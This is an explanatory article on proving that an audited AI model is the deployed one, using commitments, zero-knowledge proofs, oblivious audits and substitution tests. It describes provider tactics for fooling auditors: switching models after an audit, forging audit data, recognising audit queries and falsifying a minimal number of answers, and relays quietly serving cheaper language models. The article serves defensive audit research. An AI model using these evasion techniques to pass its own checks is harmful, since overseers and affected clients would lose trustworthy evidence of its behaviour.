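# Proving that the audited model is the deployed model: cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs in AI audits

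## The problem of the switched model, and the two cryptographic tools used against it

Cryptographic methods for auditing machine-learning models let a company prove to an outsider that its model has some property, such as treating two groups of people alike, while keeping the model secret. They also let people who later receive decisions check that the audited model made them. These methods guard against a simple fraud. Suppose a lender has two models for deciding loan applications. Model A approves men and women at nearly the same rate. Model B is more profitable and turns down far more women. The lender shows model A to an examiner, collects an accurate certificate of its fairness, and then uses model B to decide all real applications.

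The lender here is the provider, which cryptographers call the prover. It owns the model, undergoes the audit and makes the proofs. The auditor, whom they call the verifier, checks the proofs, and can be a regulator, a consulting firm or even a group of users. The client is the applicant, who sends the deployed model a query and gets a decision.

Giving the auditor the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training and that determine its answers, would not end the fraud, because an auditor with a full copy of model A still cannot see which model the lender's servers are running. Providers also refuse to share their weights, and *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) argues that they will go on refusing. Weights and training methods are worth money to competitors, and the training data may hold personal records that the law protects, as in medicine. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer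 and colleagues, 2025) adds another motive: a bank that turns down an applicant has reason to hide how its model works, because the applicant could use that knowledge to prove discrimination in court. Proofs that keep the weights secret serve all of these motives equally.

### Three deceptions

The lender's trick is model switching. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a social media platform that shows the auditor a lenient moderation model and returns to a stricter, possibly biased one after the audit. The paper notes that regulatory practice makes this easier, because auditors usually have to announce themselves in advance. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a company that answers the audit honestly and changes its model afterwards. An auditor who can only query the model has little means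 of noticing the change. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) draws the usual comparison with Volkswagen, whose engineers built cars that recognised an emissions test and ran cleanly while it lasted.

A provider can also switch models between a decision and its explanation. Regulations often require companies to explain their decisions, but a lender could use model B to refuse an applicant and model A to generate the explanation. The applicant might be told that her income was too low when model B had penalised a trait correlated with being a woman. Yadav and colleagues note that a client could in principle detect the switch by collecting many decisions and explanations and looking for contradictions, but someone applying for one loan receives only one decision and one explanation.

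In data forging, which needs no second model, the provider chooses its training or calibration data so that even a correctly conducted audit gives a misleading result. Franzese and colleagues give the example of an "easy" dataset on which a model meets a fairness requirement that it fails on real clients. Lafargue and colleagues study a similar attack, in which the provider picks the audit sample from its own records. They look for samples that pass the fairness test and resemble the full records closely enough to pass a statistical check.

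### A documented case: Llama 4 Maverick

Evaluators have found unexplained discrepancies before. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite two at Meta: inconsistencies in data the company gave researchers under the Social Science One programme, and differences in how Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved before and during an academic study. The case with the clearest first-hand record comes from a public leaderboard.

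On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model with downloadable weights. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version". In the same announcement, Meta invited readers to download Maverick without warning them that the download was a different model.

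Within days, LMArena said in a statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, that the entry was a model customised to appeal to human voters and that "Meta should have made it clearer". The site also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The experimental version's answers in these were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when LMArena rated it.

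The statements of both parties establish that voters judged one model and the public received another. They do not establish that Meta trained on test questions, a separate accusation that circulated the same week. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, called that accusation "simply not true" in a statement printed in VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. It is also doubtful that Meta broke a written rule. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. The evidence on intent comes from one senior insider, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. He later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different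 models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

The leaderboard's procedures are also in dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately on the site before the Llama 4 release, and found no guarantee that a version on the public leaderboard matched the one available to the public. Arena, as the site is now called, rejected several of the paper's claims and maintained that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The Maverick entry seems to contradict this. The policy that LMArena (2025) issued in May restricts the leaderboard to models that the public can download or use, but it describes no technical check that the model a provider connects to the site is the one everyone else gets.

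Outsiders could resolve the matter because Maverick's weights were public and LMArena could run them. The lender's weights are not public, so outsiders would have had nothing to compare.

### The demographic parity gap

An audit needs a number to measure. For fairness the common choice, which *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) also adopts for language models, is demographic parity: two groups should receive favourable decisions at the same rate. The demographic parity gap is the distance from that ideal,

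gap = | P(approval | group a) − P(approval | group b) |,

where P(approval | group a) is the share of group a that the model approves. The auditor estimates both shares on an audit set, a collection of examples with known group membership, and compares the gap with a public threshold θ.

In an example audit set of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, model A approves 600 men and 580 women, so its gap is 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02. Model B approves 600 men and 450 women, a gap of 0.15. With a threshold of θ = 0.05, model A passes and model B fails.

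American practice more often uses the ratio of the two rates than their difference. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher. Model B also fails this test, at 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Yan and Zhang suggest treating a small parity gap as a stronger version of this rule. This holds for approval rates like the lender's, but not when approvals are rare. A model that approves 4% of men and 2% of women has a gap of only 0.02 but fails the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.5.

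The gap depends only on who gets approved, not on who would have repaid. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call it the easiest fairness metric to manipulate because a provider can close the gap by approving more applicants from the group with the lower approval rate. A program that approves every applicant, for example, has a gap of zero.

### Commitments

A commitment is a short string that fixes a value without revealing it, so the value's owner cannot change it later. The simplest kind uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string. The lender commits to model A as follows.

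1. It writes the weights W to a file in an agreed format.
2. It draws a long random string r.
3. It computes com = H(W, r), where H is the hash function, and publishes com. It keeps W and r to itself.

If the lender ever wants to open the commitment, it reveals W and r, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

Such a scheme must be binding and hiding. Binding means that the lender cannot find different weights, with any random string, that produce the same com. Changing even one weight changes the hash beyond recognition. Hiding means that com reveals nothing about W, which is why the scheme includes a random string. Without it, a competitor who suspected that the lender was using a freely available model could hash that model and check whether the result matched com.

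When a model's weights are public, there is no need to hide them, and a plain hash is enough. If LMArena had run the experimental Maverick from a file and published the file's hash, anyone who downloaded the released model could have found within minutes that the two differed, though not by how much.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the auditor that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. It has a public part, the statement, and a private part, the witness, which is the evidence that makes the statement true. Both sides also know the rule for checking one against the other. In the lender's audit, the statement consists of com, the audit set S and the threshold θ. The witness is the weights W and the random string r. The rule has two conditions:

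- H(W, r) = com;
- the model with weights W has a demographic parity gap of at most θ on S.

A textbook example with small numbers shows how a provider can prove that it holds such a witness without revealing it. The provider has a secret number w = 6, and everyone knows that 5 to the power w leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. The provider wants to prove that it knows w.

1. It picks a random number k from 0 to 21, say 15, and sends the remainder of 5^15, which is 19.
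2. The auditor tosses a coin.
3. On heads the provider sends k = 15, and the auditor checks that 5^15 does leave 19. On tails it sends k + w = 21 (subtracting 22 if the sum goes over 21), and the auditor checks that 5^21 leaves the same remainder as 19 × 8. Both leave 14.

Someone who does not know w can prepare a first message that works for heads or one that works for tails, but not one that works for both, because anyone who can give both answers can subtract one from the other to find w (21 − 15 = 6). A cheat has a one-in-two chance of failing each round, and the chance of surviving 40 rounds is below one in a trillion. The auditor sees only k or k + w in any round, and either one alone is a random number. Anyone could find w in this example by trying all the possibilities, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. Proofs about neural networks also rely on random challenges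 that a cheating prover cannot foresee, but they are far more elaborate, and Franzese and colleagues warn that proving a computation often takes orders of magnitude more computing resources than running it.

Three properties define these proofs. Completeness means that a lender who follows the protocol will convince the auditor if the committed model meets the threshold. Soundness means that a lender whose statement is false will fail to convince the auditor, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns nothing about W or r beyond the fact that the statement is true, so the auditor knows that the gap is at most θ but not its exact size.

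For audits, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires a stricter form of soundness, called knowledge soundness: if the auditor accepts, the provider must possess a valid witness. This matters when the commitment is a hash. There are far more possible files than 64-character strings, so a fair model that hashes to the lender's com almost certainly exists, even though nobody could find it. A proof that such weights exist would therefore be worthless unless it also showed that the lender holds them.

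### Why an audit needs both

A commitment by itself doesn't show whether a model is fair. A lender can hash model B as easily as model A, and the two strings look equally random. Publishing com binds the lender to one model, which may be the discriminatory one.

A proof of fairness is also insufficient without a commitment. If the first condition is removed from the rule above, the proof shows only that the lender holds some weights whose gap on S is small enough. The lender could produce that proof with Model A, kept only for this purpose, or with the program that approves everybody, without ever using either to decide a real application.

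Luck and colleagues explain how the two tools work together, using the example of an insurer that approves or denies claims. The insurer publishes the commitment and proves to the auditor that the committed model meets the requirement; the auditor may then sign the commitment. The insurer then sends each client a decision with a proof of inference, a second zero-knowledge proof that the decision came from running the committed model on that client's input. If the insurer has quietly switched to model B, it cannot produce this proof, because B's weights would have to match a commitment made to model A. This protects only the decisions for which somebody requests a proof and checks it. Yadav and colleagues extend the idea to explanations by having the provider also prove that it computed its stated reasons from the committed weights.

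None of this prevents data forging. The fairness proof covers the gap on S, so a lender that knows S before training can build a model that does well on S and badly elsewhere. Luck and colleagues did this for accuracy rather than fairness, with a model that scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on new examples from the same source. The proof would have been valid because this was the committed model.

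## What an auditor can catch by asking questions alone

Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs need the provider's cooperation and a good deal of computing. Without them, an auditor can still send applications to the lender's system, record the decisions and compute the demographic parity gap. This measures the gap of whatever model gave the answers, and a random sample of 1,000 applicants from each group is usually enough to estimate it to within four or five percentage points. The test gives much less assurance about decisions on applications the auditor did not send.

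### Pinning a model down with queries

Yan and Zhang introduced manipulation-proof auditing, which is the usual formulation of this problem. The provider answers the audit honestly but may then deploy any model from a known class H, such as all linear models, that makes the same decisions on the audit set S. This condition is realistic because an auditor can repeat its questions and notice if an answer changes. An audit is ε-manipulation-proof if its estimate is within ε of the gap of every model in H that agrees with the recorded answers, whereas an ordinary estimate only has to be within ε of the gap of the model that answered.

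How much the answers constrain the provider depends on H. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everybody above some income and refuses everybody below it. If the lender refuses an applicant who earns 29,900 and approves one who earns 30,100, those two answers determine nearly all its other decisions. If the lender may use any rule, the answers determine only those two decisions.

Random sampling can therefore give an accurate estimate of the gap between groups but may leave the provider free to change that gap after the audit. In Yan and Zhang's example, the larger of two groups has 2n members, and the model can treat each of them independently, while everyone in the other group gets a refusal. The auditor questions a random half of the larger group and obtains an accurate estimate. The provider can then change its decisions about the members who weren't questioned and move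 the gap by up to 0.5.

Yan and Zhang also found a strategy for choosing questions that no deterministic strategy can beat in the worst case. At each step the auditor picks the applicant whose less helpful answer would leave the fewest questions still to ask, and it stops once all the models that fit the answers have nearly the same gap. But under standard assumptions in complexity theory, choosing questions this way is intractable, even approximately. Their workable version uses random choices and may ask considerably more questions. A recent follow-up, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), has the auditor submit one person from each group together, without ever seeing the model's decision about an individual. This makes it harder to copy the model under cover of an audit.

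### Why flexible models defeat clever questions

All of this helps only if H is narrow. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered the opposite case, a provider whose models can produce any pattern of decisions whatever. They proved that, among the models that agree with the audit, the difference between the two groups' approval rates can vary over a range of width

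2 − (share of group a audited + share of group b audited).

The difference is signed here, so it runs from −1 to 1 and the widest possible range is 2. An auditor who questions 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8. The formula depends only on the share of each group questioned, so a random sample with the same shares does as well as the best strategy, even one that adapts to earlier answers. This is because, when any pattern of decisions is possible, the decision about one applicant carries no information about the next.

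An auditor who does not know the provider's model class is in the same position, because they cannot rule anything out. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues argue that the conclusion also applies to models that can give any desired answers on the audit set while following a different rule almost everywhere else, as large modern models often can.

Ordinary models do not always have this much freedom. The same researchers tested linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees on three datasets, in 500 configurations, with audits that covered 10% of each dataset. The more easily a configuration could fit random labels, the more room it left for manipulation. On two of the datasets, income and student results, the most flexible configurations left a range of almost 2. On the two larger datasets, the configurations that predicted best on new data were much less flexible, and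 random questions are effective at limiting how far they can be manipulated. An honest provider would probably choose one of these configurations anyway.

The provider picks the model class and declares it to the auditor before the audit, so a dishonest provider can pick one that is hard to audit. In most combinations of model family and dataset, switching from the most accurate configuration to the most manipulable one reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues conclude that regulators should have more than query access, or should require certificates of the model's properties.

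### How far the gap can move

These results leave open how much harm a provider can do when the auditor has a fixed number of questions. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, answer this with a formula. After an honest audit, the provider can always find a model that agrees with every audited answer and increases the gap by at least

(N − B) / s_max,

or by at least zero if B is larger than N. The symbols refer to a fixed list of people on whom both sides measure the gap:

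- B is the number of people the auditor may ask about.
- s_max is the number of people in the larger of the two groups.
- N is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap. It counts the refused members of the group with the higher approval rate and the approved members of the other group.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the provider wants to reverse all N decisions. Each reversal moves one group's approval rate by one divided by that group's size, so by at least 1/s_max. The auditor can block at most B reversals by asking about those people, so at least N − B remain.

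If a lender approves 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, the gap is 0. Since the rates are equal, either group can be treated as the favoured one, and here it is the men. Then N = 500 refused men + 500 approved women = 1,000. With B = 200 questions, the gap can still rise by (1,000 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.8. For instance, if the auditor asks about 100 of the refused men and 100 of the approved women, the lender can approve the other 400 refused men and refuse the other 400 approved women. It then approves 900 men and 100 women without changing any of the 200 audited answers.

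This result assumes the best possible audit, in which the auditor somehow knew in advance whom the lender had refused. If the auditor instead picks 200 people at random, about half the questions are wasted on decisions the lender doesn't want to reverse, and the gap can rise to about 0.9. A random audit would have to cover about 1,900 of the 2,000 people to keep the rise below 0.05.

The best choice of questions for blocking reversals is also useless for measuring fairness. A sample made up of refused men and approved women shows a gap of 1 when the true gap is 0. Verma and colleagues therefore derive further bounds for an auditor whose sample must also estimate the gap correctly to within a tolerance α. For a sample with equal numbers from both groups, the bound becomes

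(N − (B/2)(1 + t)) / s,

where t is the audited model's gap plus α, and s is the size of each group when the two are equal. In the lender's case, with α = 0.05, it comes to 0.895. An auditor who wants an honest measurement has to accept more room for manipulation.

The bounds assume an unrestricted provider, which can deploy any set of decisions consistent with the audit. They also ignore the cost of manipulation, though a lender that approved nearly every man and refused nearly every woman would lose a great deal of money. When Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regression or small neural network that still agreed with the audit, the gap always grew by less than the bound. On COMPAS, a set of American criminal records that researchers use for predicting reoffending, logistic regression could widen the gap very little after about 50 questions. A few dozen questions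 may therefore be good protection for an auditor who knows that the lender uses logistic regression, but the auditor has only the lender's word for that.

### Knowing the right answers in advance

In the cases so far, the provider answers the audit truthfully and misbehaves later. It can also recognise the audit and give false answers during it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied whether an auditor can detect this by comparing the answers with those a sensible model would produce.

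Public knowledge does not help an auditor catch a lying provider. If the provider knows which models the auditor would find plausible, it can look for one that is also fair and use it to answer the auditor's questions. The proof assumes only that at least one such model exists. A well-known benchmark dataset is therefore a poor basis for catching lies.

An auditor can do better with a private dataset, such as its own records of past borrowers with the correct decision for each, that the lender has never seen. The auditor flags the lender if its answers differ from the records too often. A dishonest lender will then try to make its answers look fair while changing as few of its model's real answers as possible. Methods for doing this already exist, because engineers solve the same problem when they repair an unfair model. The lender applies the repair only to its audit answers and leaves its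 real decisions unchanged.

Whether the auditor notices depends on how unfair its own records are and how much disagreement with them it must tolerate. If the records show no gap, false answers that close the gap move the lender's answers closer to the records, so the auditor cannot detect the change. If the records show a large gap and good models rarely disagree with them, the auditor will probably detect it.

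Garcia Bourrée and colleagues measured the effect on models that predicted employment from census data and attributes such as smiling from photographs of celebrities. The manipulations could change the measured gap by 10 to 20 percentage points. With a suitable threshold and audits of up to 5,000 examples, the amount a provider could hide fell towards zero for smiling, but it stayed above zero in the other three cases, however large the audit. Smiling is easy to recognise, so an auditor can treat even a few disagreements as suspicious. Whether a borrower will repay is much harder to predict, and an honest lender's model will often disagree with the auditor's records, so lending probably belongs with the harder cases.

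### Hiding the questions

A provider that knows exactly which answers the auditor will use can pass by falsifying only a few of them. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that the provider must falsify at least (gap − θ) × n_min answers, where θ is the permitted gap and n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set. With 200 men and 200 women, two false answers hide an excess of 0.01 over the permitted gap. As a real example of a company watching an auditor's questions, they cite a 2025 Reuters report, which said that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found.

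Their remedy is an oblivious audit, in which the provider answers many questions without learning which answers count. It relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry. The auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position it wants and 0s everywhere else. The provider combines the list, still encrypted, with its database and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read.

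1. The lender and the auditor agree on a large candidate set of applicants.
2. The lender runs its model on all of them and stores the decisions in a table. It sends the auditor a digest of the table, a commitment that prevents later changes.
3. The auditor secretly draws a random audit set from the candidates and retrieves those decisions by private information retrieval. It can check that the replies come from the committed table.
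4. The auditor computes the gap. It also looks at a few check queries, for which it already knows the model's true decision, perhaps from using the public service. A mismatch exposes the lender.

The lender does not learn the audit set, and the auditor sees no more decisions than in an ordinary audit. The model needs no changes, and no cryptography is applied to it.

In a candidate set of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the lender needs ten false answers instead of two to hide an excess of 0.01. The extra false answers don't by themselves make cheating easier to catch, because the chance that a check query hits a false answer depends on their proportion, and ten in 2,000 is the same proportion as two in 400. The auditor's advantage comes from the lender's uncertainty about the sample. If the lender brings the gap on the whole candidate set down to exactly θ, it will fail about half the time, because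 a random sample can show a larger gap than the set it came from. To pass reliably, the lender must bring the gap below θ, which takes more false answers.

In simulations, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues set θ at half the model's true gap and made the candidate set twice as large as the audit set. They assumed that the provider fails to recognise a check query 80% of the time. With 50 check queries, the results included these:

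| Data and groups compared | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card defaults, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection improved everywhere, but it remained very unlikely for the Twitter data, where the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates. The improvement is also partly due to the design of the simulation. The counts for the oblivious audit are for a provider that removes its whole gap for safety, whereas the provider in the ordinary audit removes half. A provider willing to accept an even chance of passing could have removed half in the oblivious audit too, and would then have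 been about as hard to catch as in the ordinary one.

The overhead is small. A 128 KiB table can hold about a million yes-or-no decisions, and retrieving one entry from it took about one millisecond and 8 KiB of traffic. Retrieval took 0.12 seconds for a 1 GiB table and 3.6 seconds for an 8 GiB table. These times exclude the preparation both sides do beforehand. Most of the lender's work is likely to be running its model on every candidate.

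Even if the auditor hides its questions, the lender could fill the whole table with model A's decisions and keep using model B for its clients. Because it knows who the candidates are, it could also behave well towards them and badly towards everyone else. If the lender has a say in choosing the candidates, it may propose a selection that makes its model look good. Lafargue and colleagues constructed samples showing that statistical checks for representativeness can miss this.

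The check queries offer some protection against model switching if the auditor takes the known decisions from the live service. Models A and B in the lender's example approve 580 and 450 women out of 1,000, so they disagree about at least 130 of them. An auditor who secretly submitted ten of the 1,000 applications, chosen at random, would find a mismatch with the table at least 75% of the time (1 − 0.87^10). This works only while the lender cannot tell the tests from real people's loan applications.

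### Testing for a substituted language model

Customers of language models face a related problem. They often buy access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send a prompt and receive text. Many use a relay, a company that resells access to other companies' models. A dishonest relay can charge for an expensive model and answer with a cheap one. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so tests for this substitution compare distributions of answers rather than two individual answers.

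In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), the auditor repeatedly sends a set of short probes to the suspect service and to a trusted reference, and sorts the replies to each probe into categories. A chi-square test checks whether the two sets of counts differ by more than chance. A relay may recognise some probes and pass them to the genuine model, leaving evidence of substitution in only a few of the tests. The auditor therefore combines the results with a method suited to finding a few strong signals among many weak ones.

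Substitution is harder to detect when the provider replaces only a fraction of the answers. It is also harder to detect because honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that tolerates these differences. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model and runs that model on its own computer.

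1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and scores how surprising each reply is to the advertised model.
2. It finds the temperature at which the replies as a whole look typical. This absorbs most of the effect of honest settings, which shift all the replies together.
3. It counts the replies that still look very unusual and compares the count with a threshold. The threshold comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

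The test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of 26 honest services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, two models with downloadable weights. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. One audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took between two and eight minutes on one graphics processor. Mei and colleagues also calibrated two older methods, model equality testing and a rank-based uniformity test, to accept the same range of honest settings. With that calibration, neither method ever detected 10% substitution by the main substitutes in short replies.

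The test does worst when the substitute closely resembles the advertised model. It missed Qwen3.6-27B, the release before Qwen3.8-27B, about two-thirds of the time when one provider used it for 10% of short replies. In longer replies from the developer's own platform, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when it wrote a quarter of the answers. The test can also flag services that customers might not regard as fraudulent. One service that openly adds its own instructions to every prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones.

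Long conversations can also make an auditor's tests unreliable. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model continuing another model's conversation picks up some of that model's style. Tests that compare its replies with samples from fresh conversations may then miss a substitution. They may also flag honest providers, because a long conversation changes the genuine model's replies too. When the reference samples came from fresh conversations, a standard equality test rejected the genuine model in at least 55% of trials for each of the nine models Tian examined.

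In Tian's alternative, LINEUP, the auditor sends the full conversation history to the official service several times at each turn under audit, then ranks the suspect reply among the official ones by how much it resembles the advertised model. If the relay is honest, every rank is equally likely, so replies that repeatedly rank last suggest a substitute. In tests with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the advertised models, LINEUP falsely flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and detected 81% of dishonest ones after four turns. The 16 reference calls cost about 45 cents for Sonnet.

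All these tests need the genuine model's answers from a source other than the provider under suspicion. A customer who distrusts a relay can get them from the developer, or by running the model if its weights are public. Loan applicants have no second source for the lender's model, and neither do customers who suspect that the developer of a closed model has switched versions. They have a reference only if the lender or developer committed to a specific model before the dispute began, in a form that it cannot later deny.

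## Step one: deciding what to commit to, and publishing the commitment

When a lender uses a model to decide loan applications, software first turns each application into numbers, the model turns the numbers into a score, and a rule turns the score into an approval or a refusal. If the lender commits only to the model's weights, it can change the software or the rule, and its proofs will still pass.

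Suppose model A gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and during the audit the lender approves everyone who scores at least 60, which gives model A's gap of 0.02. After the audit, the lender keeps the cut-off at 60 for men but raises it to 66 for women, of whom only 450 in 1,000 now pass. The gap rises to 0.15, the same as model B's, although the weights haven't changed. A woman rejected with a score of 63 can still get a valid proof of inference, because the committed weights did produce her score. A lender can also get an unfair model through the audit by using a lower cut-off for women, then stop using it afterwards. So the commitment has to include the cut-off for every group, and the proof of inference has to cover the decision as well as the score.

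### What determines a decision

| Part of the system | What the provider could do if the commitment left it out |
|---|---|
| Weights | Replace model A with model B |
| Architecture (the arrangement of the model's operations) | Keep the weights but skip some layers |
| Input processing | Treat a missing income as average in the audit and as zero in real applications |
| Thresholds and override rules | Raise the cut-off for one group |
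| Source of randomness | Rerun a randomised model until it gives the preferred answer |
| Explanation settings | Adjust them until a harmless reason comes out on top |
| Hidden prompt of a language model | Add an instruction to be strict with certain applicants |

For language models, *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proofs about commercial services, gives the fullest list of what to commit to. The list includes the weights in the exact number format that the servers use, because storing them at lower precision saves money but changes the model's answers. It also includes the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the units a model reads), the hidden prompts, the rule for choosing each next word and the conditions for stopping. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for models with public weights, explains why the stopping conditions should be included. Without them, a server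 could cut a valid reply short and the shortened reply would still count as valid.

Sable does not allow hidden prompts. The client must see the whole text that the model read and rejects any proof about a text with a hidden opening, so a company that treats its prompt as a trade secret cannot use Sable. FlashProve-Next puts the prompt inside the commitment, padded to a standard length, and every proof shows that the model read it. Clients then know that the prompt has not changed since the provider committed to it, but they cannot see its wording, so somebody has to audit the model with that prompt in place.

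Random choices must follow a rule that the provider cannot manipulate. Sable seeds all random choices with a hash of the weight commitment, the prompt, the settings and a fresh random number from the client.

Some parts can be public. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) hide the weights and training data but reveal the architecture. Solberg publishes a second hash for all the constants outside the weights, including tables that stand in for mathematical functions. This hash must never come from the server, because a server that chose the tables could change the model's behaviour without changing the weights. If the audit will include a proof of training, the provider also commits to its training data and the random numbers it used in training, as Luck and colleagues describe.

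### Hashes and the cost of recomputing them

A Merkle tree commits the provider to a whole file, as a plain hash does, but also lets the provider reveal one part and prove that it belongs to the file. The provider cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. The root is the commitment. To show that a block belongs to a file of eight blocks, the provider reveals the block and three other hashes (20 for a file of a million blocks), from which anyone can recompute the root.

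Hashing is fast on an ordinary computer but slow inside a zero-knowledge proof. In ZkAudit, the protocol of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the provider publishes hashes of its data and weights, then hashes the weights again within the proof to show that they match. Common hash functions scramble individual bits, and a proof system needs many steps to reproduce this with arithmetic on whole numbers. Solberg measured 2.8 microseconds of proving time for each 64-byte step of the hash function BLAKE3. At that rate, hashing 32 billion one-byte weights would add about 23 minutes to every proof, while Sable's entire proof for a model of that size takes a minute and a half for a text of 4,096 tokens.

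Song uses Poseidon2, a hash function built from additions and multiplications, which proof systems handle well. Solberg prefers to keep BLAKE3 and avoid depending on the security of a second hash function.

### Polynomial commitments

Sable avoids the 23 minutes by committing to the weights as a polynomial, the form its proof system already uses. For example, the weights 3 and 2 become the polynomial f(x) = 3 + 2x. The provider commits to f and can later prove its value at any point the auditor names, without revealing the weights. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so checking one random point from an extremely large range will almost certainly expose a substitute.

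The KZG scheme, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, compresses the whole polynomial into one short value. It uses a secret number s that nobody should know. The public sees only powers such as g^s and g^(s²) and cannot work out s from them, just as it could not work out w in the textbook proof above if the numbers were large. The provider uses these powers to compute the commitment, g^f(s).

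Anyone who learned s could cheat. If s is 5, f(5) = 13, but the polynomial 8 + x also equals 13 when x is 5. A provider that knew s could therefore commit to the weights 3 and 2 and later claim they were 8 and 1. To prevent this, KZG needs a trusted setup, in which many people each contribute a random secret and destroy it. s stays unknown as long as at least one participant was honest. ZkAudit can reuse the same setup for every audit, including a public one that had more than 75 participants by 2024. It can also use inner-product arguments, a kind of polynomial commitment that needs no trusted setup but generally takes longer to check.

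Polynomial commitments, like hashes, need added randomness to hide the weights. This matters more when the provider commits to a model one row at a time. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof of training for language models, the rounded weights in a row have such a small range that, without this randomness, an auditor could confirm a guess about a single row.

### Message authentication codes

Some protocols have the provider and the auditor exchange messages throughout the proof. These can replace the public commitment with message authentication codes, which are cheap even for millions of weights. The auditor holds a secret number Δ and, for each weight w, another secret K. A preparatory protocol gives the provider a tag,

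M = K + Δ × w (modulo a large prime),

without showing w to the auditor or the secrets to the provider. With the prime 101, Δ = 12, K = 30 and w = 7, the tag is 30 + 84 = 114, which leaves 13. To pretend that w was 8, the provider would need the tag 25, and it can only find that by guessing Δ. Tags also add up in the same way as the weights do, so both sides can follow the additions in a neural network at almost no cost.

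This method is weak for public audits because the tags convince only the auditor who holds Δ. Anyone who knows Δ can forge them, so a client who did not take part in the protocol has no reason to trust a transcript of it. The lender must publish a commitment for its applicants and prove that the tagged weights match it.

### The commit-and-prove problem

The same difficulty arises whenever an audit combines different proof systems. One may be best for proving fairness and another for proving live decisions, and each works best with a different form of commitment. Cryptographers call a proof about the contents of an outside commitment "commit-and-prove". The obvious solution is to recompute the commitment inside the proof, but this can take more computation than the rest of the proof.

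Lycklama, Viand and colleagues presented Artemis, which needs less computation than earlier methods, at USENIX Security in 2025. Inside the proof, Artemis evaluates the polynomial formed by the weights at a random point, with a random mask to keep the value secret. Outside the proof, it checks that the published commitment gives the same value. This works with any polynomial commitment scheme in which adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their polynomials, including schemes that need no trusted setup. For the image classifier VGG, checking the commitment made proofs take more than eleven times as much computation with earlier methods, but added at most a fifth with Artemis.

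### Why the provider commits to an integer model

A proof needs a calculation with one correct result, but servers usually run neural networks in floating point. Floating point keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 when calculated from left to right, because rounding removes the 1, but equals 1 if the subtraction is done first. Solberg notes that the order varies with the software and with how many requests a server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial language models give varying answers even at temperature 0, where they should always pick the most likely word.

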